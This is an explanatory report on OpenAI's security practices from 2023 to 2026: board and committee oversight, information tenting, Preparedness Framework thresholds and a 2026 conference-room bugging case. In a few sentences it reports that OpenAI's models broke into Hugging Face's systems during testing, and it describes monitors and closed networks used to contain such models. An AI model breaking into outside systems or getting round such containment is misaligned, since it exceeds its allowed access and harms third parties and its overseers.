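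Protecting weights does protect some ideas, since an expert with a copy of a model can infer parts of its design. But OpenAI announced the measure most relevant to the 2023 theft later, on September 16, 2024. In *An update on our safety & security practices*, it said it was pursuing "expanded internal information segmentation", along with more staff for round-the-clock security monitoring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later recommended dividing up internal information. The announcement came two months after the Times had revealed the breach, but OpenAI did not connect the two or explain which information it would divide.

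### Nakasone joins the board

Nakasone was an Army general who had helped create US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. President Trump chose him in 2018 to lead Cyber Command and the NSA, and he kept both posts under President Biden until he retired in February 2024, according to Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). He then became founding director of an institute of national defense at Vanderbilt University, according to the university's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024).

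In its announcement, OpenAI (2024) said Nakasone would first join the new Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI listed its training supercomputers, sensitive model weights and customers' data as things it had to secure, but did not list research ideas. It also hoped he would help it understand how AI could detect attacks on institutions such as hospitals, schools and banks.

Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013 to expose the agency's surveillance, saw a different purpose. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote the next day (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*). He called the appointment a "calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" and said there was only one reason for a company to make it. He did not name it, but his history with the agency suggests that he meant surveillance. Nakasone had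 also publicly supported renewing Section 702 (Peters, *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*), which lets American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants.

Snowden offered no evidence of an arrangement to share ChatGPT users' data with the government, and none has become public since. The worry is still understandable, because millions of people tell ChatGPT things they would not want a government to read. The government can already demand data through the courts and laws such as Section 702, whoever sits on OpenAI's board. But a former NSA director could make the company more willing to cooperate voluntarily, and outsiders would struggle to detect that.

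The argument for appointing Nakasone is that few people know more about how states break into networks. The NSA, which he had led, breaks into other countries' networks and defends American systems against the same methods. If the highest security level requires government help, a director who knows the agencies can also make that help easier to get. OpenAI already had some of this expertise from consulting Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. A board seat gave Nakasone the authority, which an adviser lacks, to question management and vote on its decisions. However, directors do not run a company's defenses from day to day, and his presence alone could not make a staff forum like the one breached in 2023 any safer.

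### The Safety and Security Committee since 2024

The committee that Nakasone joined was about two weeks old and already had critics. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI formed it after dissolving its superalignment team and weeks after that team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. OpenAI's founding notice (2024) named four directors to lead the committee: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also joined, including Matt Knight, the head of security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards, with Altman and his staff helping to judge their own work.

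Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported that Altman had left the committee in September 2024 and that it had gained stronger powers. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board that summer, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Together with the full board, they could now delay a model's release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

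When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the for-profit company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the committee's remit covers safety and security practices at both. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, so he has no duty to the company's shareholders. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation said he would be a non-voting observer at the company.

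Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, welcomed the committee's use of its powers but noted that the public does not know which models it delayed, or why. The group also found no public evidence that the part-time directors had their own staff to help oversee the company. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said the committee would oversee its investigation. It is not known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

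Nakasone remained an independent director of the Foundation in June 2026 and also sat on the company's board. OpenAI named him as a committee member in September 2024, and nothing public suggests that he has since left. Published accounts describe decisions of the committee as a whole, and none attributes a proposal, a vote or a change in OpenAI's security to him.

It is also unclear how much the committee deals with stolen ideas. Its known interventions are about releasing models, and Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI has never publicly defined the "safety and security" decisions the committee has the right to approve. That phrase would surely cover a theft of model weights but might not cover a theft from a staff forum.

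## Tighter access and the recording-device case, 2025 to 2026

In the two years after the Times revealed the breach, OpenAI publicly described more of its security and reportedly limited which employees could know about sensitive projects. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged one of its engineers over an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty. The recorder could have picked up conversations in the room, whereas the 2023 hacker read employees' written discussions.

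### OpenAI's statements in the spring of 2025

*Security on the Path to AGI*, which OpenAI posted on March 26, 2025, covers the company's ordinary office systems more than the six measures of May 2024 did. SpecterOps, an outside security firm, was running continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. Messaging tools normally count as corporate systems, so these tests could have covered the kind of system that the hacker entered in 2023. OpenAI did not publish the results. Hacktron's researchers reached the company's main code repository in July 2026 by a route that SpecterOps had either missed or never had the chance to test.

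OpenAI also raised its top reward for outsiders who report a serious flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. Someone who finds a way into a staff forum can therefore profit legally by reporting it, although an intelligence service could easily pay more. For new data centers, OpenAI promised "zero-trust" designs, which check every request, even from inside the company's network. The company did not mention any limits on what employees could tell one another.

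In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program to help other governments build data centers and use its models. In an undated security statement for the program, OpenAI promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and said nobody would get such access without its direct approval. OpenAI also said it would keep investing in defenses against insider threats and would assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, because some models might be too dangerous for some locations.

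A foreign data center used only to run models for users needs the model weights, but not the company's research notes or training code. The program therefore places the weights in more buildings, where more people could gain access to them, while most algorithmic secrets can stay in San Francisco. Both documents contain OpenAI's own promises and descriptions, without test results or an outside audit.

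### Reported limits on who may know

On July 8, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff, citing several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* relayed that the work had started in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released its rival model in January 2025.

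The main change was "information tenting", which limited employees to projects for which they had specific clearance. For example, The Decoder reported that people working on o1, code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved an internet connection, and had introduced biometric access controls, which check a physical trait such as a fingerprint.

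OpenAI did not confirm these details. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs", and OpenAI denied that it was responding to a particular breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. But its own statements support the general picture. It had announced in September 2024 that it was dividing up internal information, and it later said it had restricted access to sensitive work.

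OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, so it was limiting discussion of at least one project before DeepSeek's release. That release may have sped up the restrictions, but it did not prompt the first of them. Tenting also would not have prevented the distillation that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of.

Tenting is much better suited to limiting a theft like the one in 2023. Suppose a company divides its research into 20 equal projects and lets each researcher read about only one. An intruder who takes over one researcher's account then sees a twentieth of the research instead of all of it. This works only if the company divides its chat channels and documents as strictly as its meetings and the intruder has not taken over an administrator's account.

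### The cost to researchers

In the same example, 1,000 researchers who can all talk freely form 499,500 possible pairs. Dividing them into 20 closed groups of 50 leaves 24,500 pairs, or about 5 percent. This cuts what one stolen account exposes by 95 percent, and the number of pairs who can discuss their projects by about the same proportion. The real loss is smaller because most of those pairs would never have had a useful conversation, but managers can't know in advance which ones would have.

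There is little direct evidence from OpenAI. City AM mentioned increased friction among staff but gave no example or figure. Tenting could plausibly lead two teams to run the same failed experiment, or keep a researcher from learning that a colleague has already solved a problem. It could also keep safety staff from noticing a danger in a project they are not cleared to see.

The American atomic bomb project is an older comparison. The army tried to restrict scientists to what they needed for their own tasks, and the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that this had delayed the bomb. Szilard had fought with the army over these rules, so he was not a neutral witness. At the Los Alamos laboratory, J. Robert Oppenheimer won permission for scientists to discuss their work much more freely. They produced a working weapon in a little over two years, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed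 its design to the Soviet Union.

An AI company probably loses least by limiting access to a few methods that would be valuable to a rival and leaving the rest open to all staff. It would have to recognize those methods early, when they may be only a promising result in a chat thread.

### Stricter security for more capable models

The Preparedness Framework instead bases the required protection on what a model can do. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and the two main thresholds are High and Critical. Under the version published in April 2025, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do severe harm even if OpenAI never released it.

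A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from several days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI treated the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold as enough to require stronger protection, without claiming that it definitely had.

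OpenAI said it was adding isolated test environments, more monitoring, encryption and other protections for model weights, and restrictions on the networks and tools that high-capability models could use. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard. Automated monitors would read the model's written reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including in training, and alert security staff to risky behavior. The company did not say which work it had paused or what kind of attacker the new controls should stop.

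OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing the month before. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company paused some training and introduced new security protocols after that incident. Astra was not involved, but several of the August measures make as much sense for containing a model as for preventing theft. A closed network hinders both escape and theft, while encrypting the weights mainly protects against copying.

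The restrictions in the August post applied to networks and tools, and OpenAI announced no new limits on which employees could read or discuss the research behind Astra. This is because the framework depends on measuring a model's hacking ability, which OpenAI can do only once it has a model to test. By then its researchers have spent months discussing the methods that produced the model, and there is no comparable test for ideas shared in a staff forum.

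### The recorder in the conference room

Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in one of the company's San Francisco buildings. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The television was in an executive conference room where people often discussed unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments.

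The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Abdulrahman Alfozan near it about six times in September. Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, was not authorized to use the room. The criminal complaint also alleges that he used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. In early October, the camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television, the FBI said, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

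Prosecutors allege that a second recorder was in a bag that Alfozan left in another room along with his wallet and identification. Accounts of October 5 differ. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* captioned a camera image from that day as showing him planting a device. OpenAI had found the first recorder five days earlier, so the image may come from the footage that the FBI described as showing Alfozan checking behind the television.

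The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. At a November 17 hearing, Judge Vince Chhabria set the trial for January 20, 2027, after the defense asked for a speedy trial (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*). The judge was also concerned that the defense was not getting all the evidence it should.

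Alfozan is presumed innocent. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or alleged that a foreign government directed him. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, nonetheless responded to the arrest by promising to protect American intellectual property from "foreign threats". To convict Alfozan on the existing charge, prosecutors do not have to prove that the conversations were valuable or that he meant to give them to anyone.

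Saudi Arabia has come up mainly in the argument over bail. On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held after prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026)). KQED reported that the judge was also concerned about a Saudi government offer to pay a "possibly limitless" share of the bail. Such ties bear on whether a defendant might flee, but they are weak evidence that he was collecting secrets for anyone.

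Tse changed his mind on November 24 and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay half, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest (Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). The judge cited a lack of evidence that Alfozan had been spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). In its motion for release, the defense wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026, citing CNBC).

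The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. They alleged that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations up to September 2026, according to *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), a summary of the court papers by the local outlet Focal News. At least one recording reportedly involved representatives of a foreign government, and many might contain trade secrets. Investigators also said they had found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. His lawyer said he was complying with the terms of his release and was not a flight risk. On December 3, Alfozan was free on bond, with a hearing on the request due that afternoon.

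These filings can be reconciled because a recording can contain a trade secret without showing what the person who made it intended to do with it. Prosecutors would need evidence of that intent to charge him with theft of trade secrets. Nobody has tested the new allegation at trial.

### How the two cases compare

| | 2023 breach | 2026 recording-device case |
|---|---|---|
| What was exposed | Employees' written discussions of AI technology | Possibly executives' conversations; prosecutors allege dozens of recordings |
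| Suspected source | An unidentified hacker, whom executives believed to be a private individual | An engineer at the company, who has pleaded not guilty |
| Time to detection | Unknown; OpenAI knew by April 2023 | About two days for the first recorder; unknown for the other alleged recordings |
| Referral to the FBI | None | Yes, with an arrest nine days after the discovery |
| Public disclosure | Through the Times in July 2024, about 15 months after OpenAI told its staff | October 13, 2026, 13 days after the discovery |

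OpenAI handled the second case far more openly and got outside help, which it had not sought in 2023. But the circumstances were also easier, because OpenAI had a physical device and a suspect on camera, and it said its own AI models had helped trace the device to him. Once prosecutors unsealed the complaint on October 13, the company could hardly have kept quiet. The case is therefore only modest evidence that OpenAI would report an anonymous intrusion today.

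The fast detection time of two days may be misleading. If the recordings prosecutors describe are real and Alfozan made them, he went unnoticed for longer, and OpenAI found only the last device. He joined the same month that the Financial Times reported closer vetting of staff and biometric access controls. Either the conference room door had no such control, or the control did not stop an engineer who had no authority to be there.

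After the arrest, OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about those assets, but a recorder in a conference room would instead capture plans and research ideas, which the company did not mention. Encrypting the weights would not have protected those conversations or the forum breached in 2023.

Tenting would have helped with the forum, but it does less against a hidden microphone. It can keep an engineer out of a meeting, as OpenAI's rules apparently did here, but a recorder picks up whatever the people with clearance say. Executives also discuss many projects in the same room, so one device there could undo much of the separation between teams. Searching rooms for devices, locking doors and disabling spare USB ports are old defenses against this, and cheap for an AI company.
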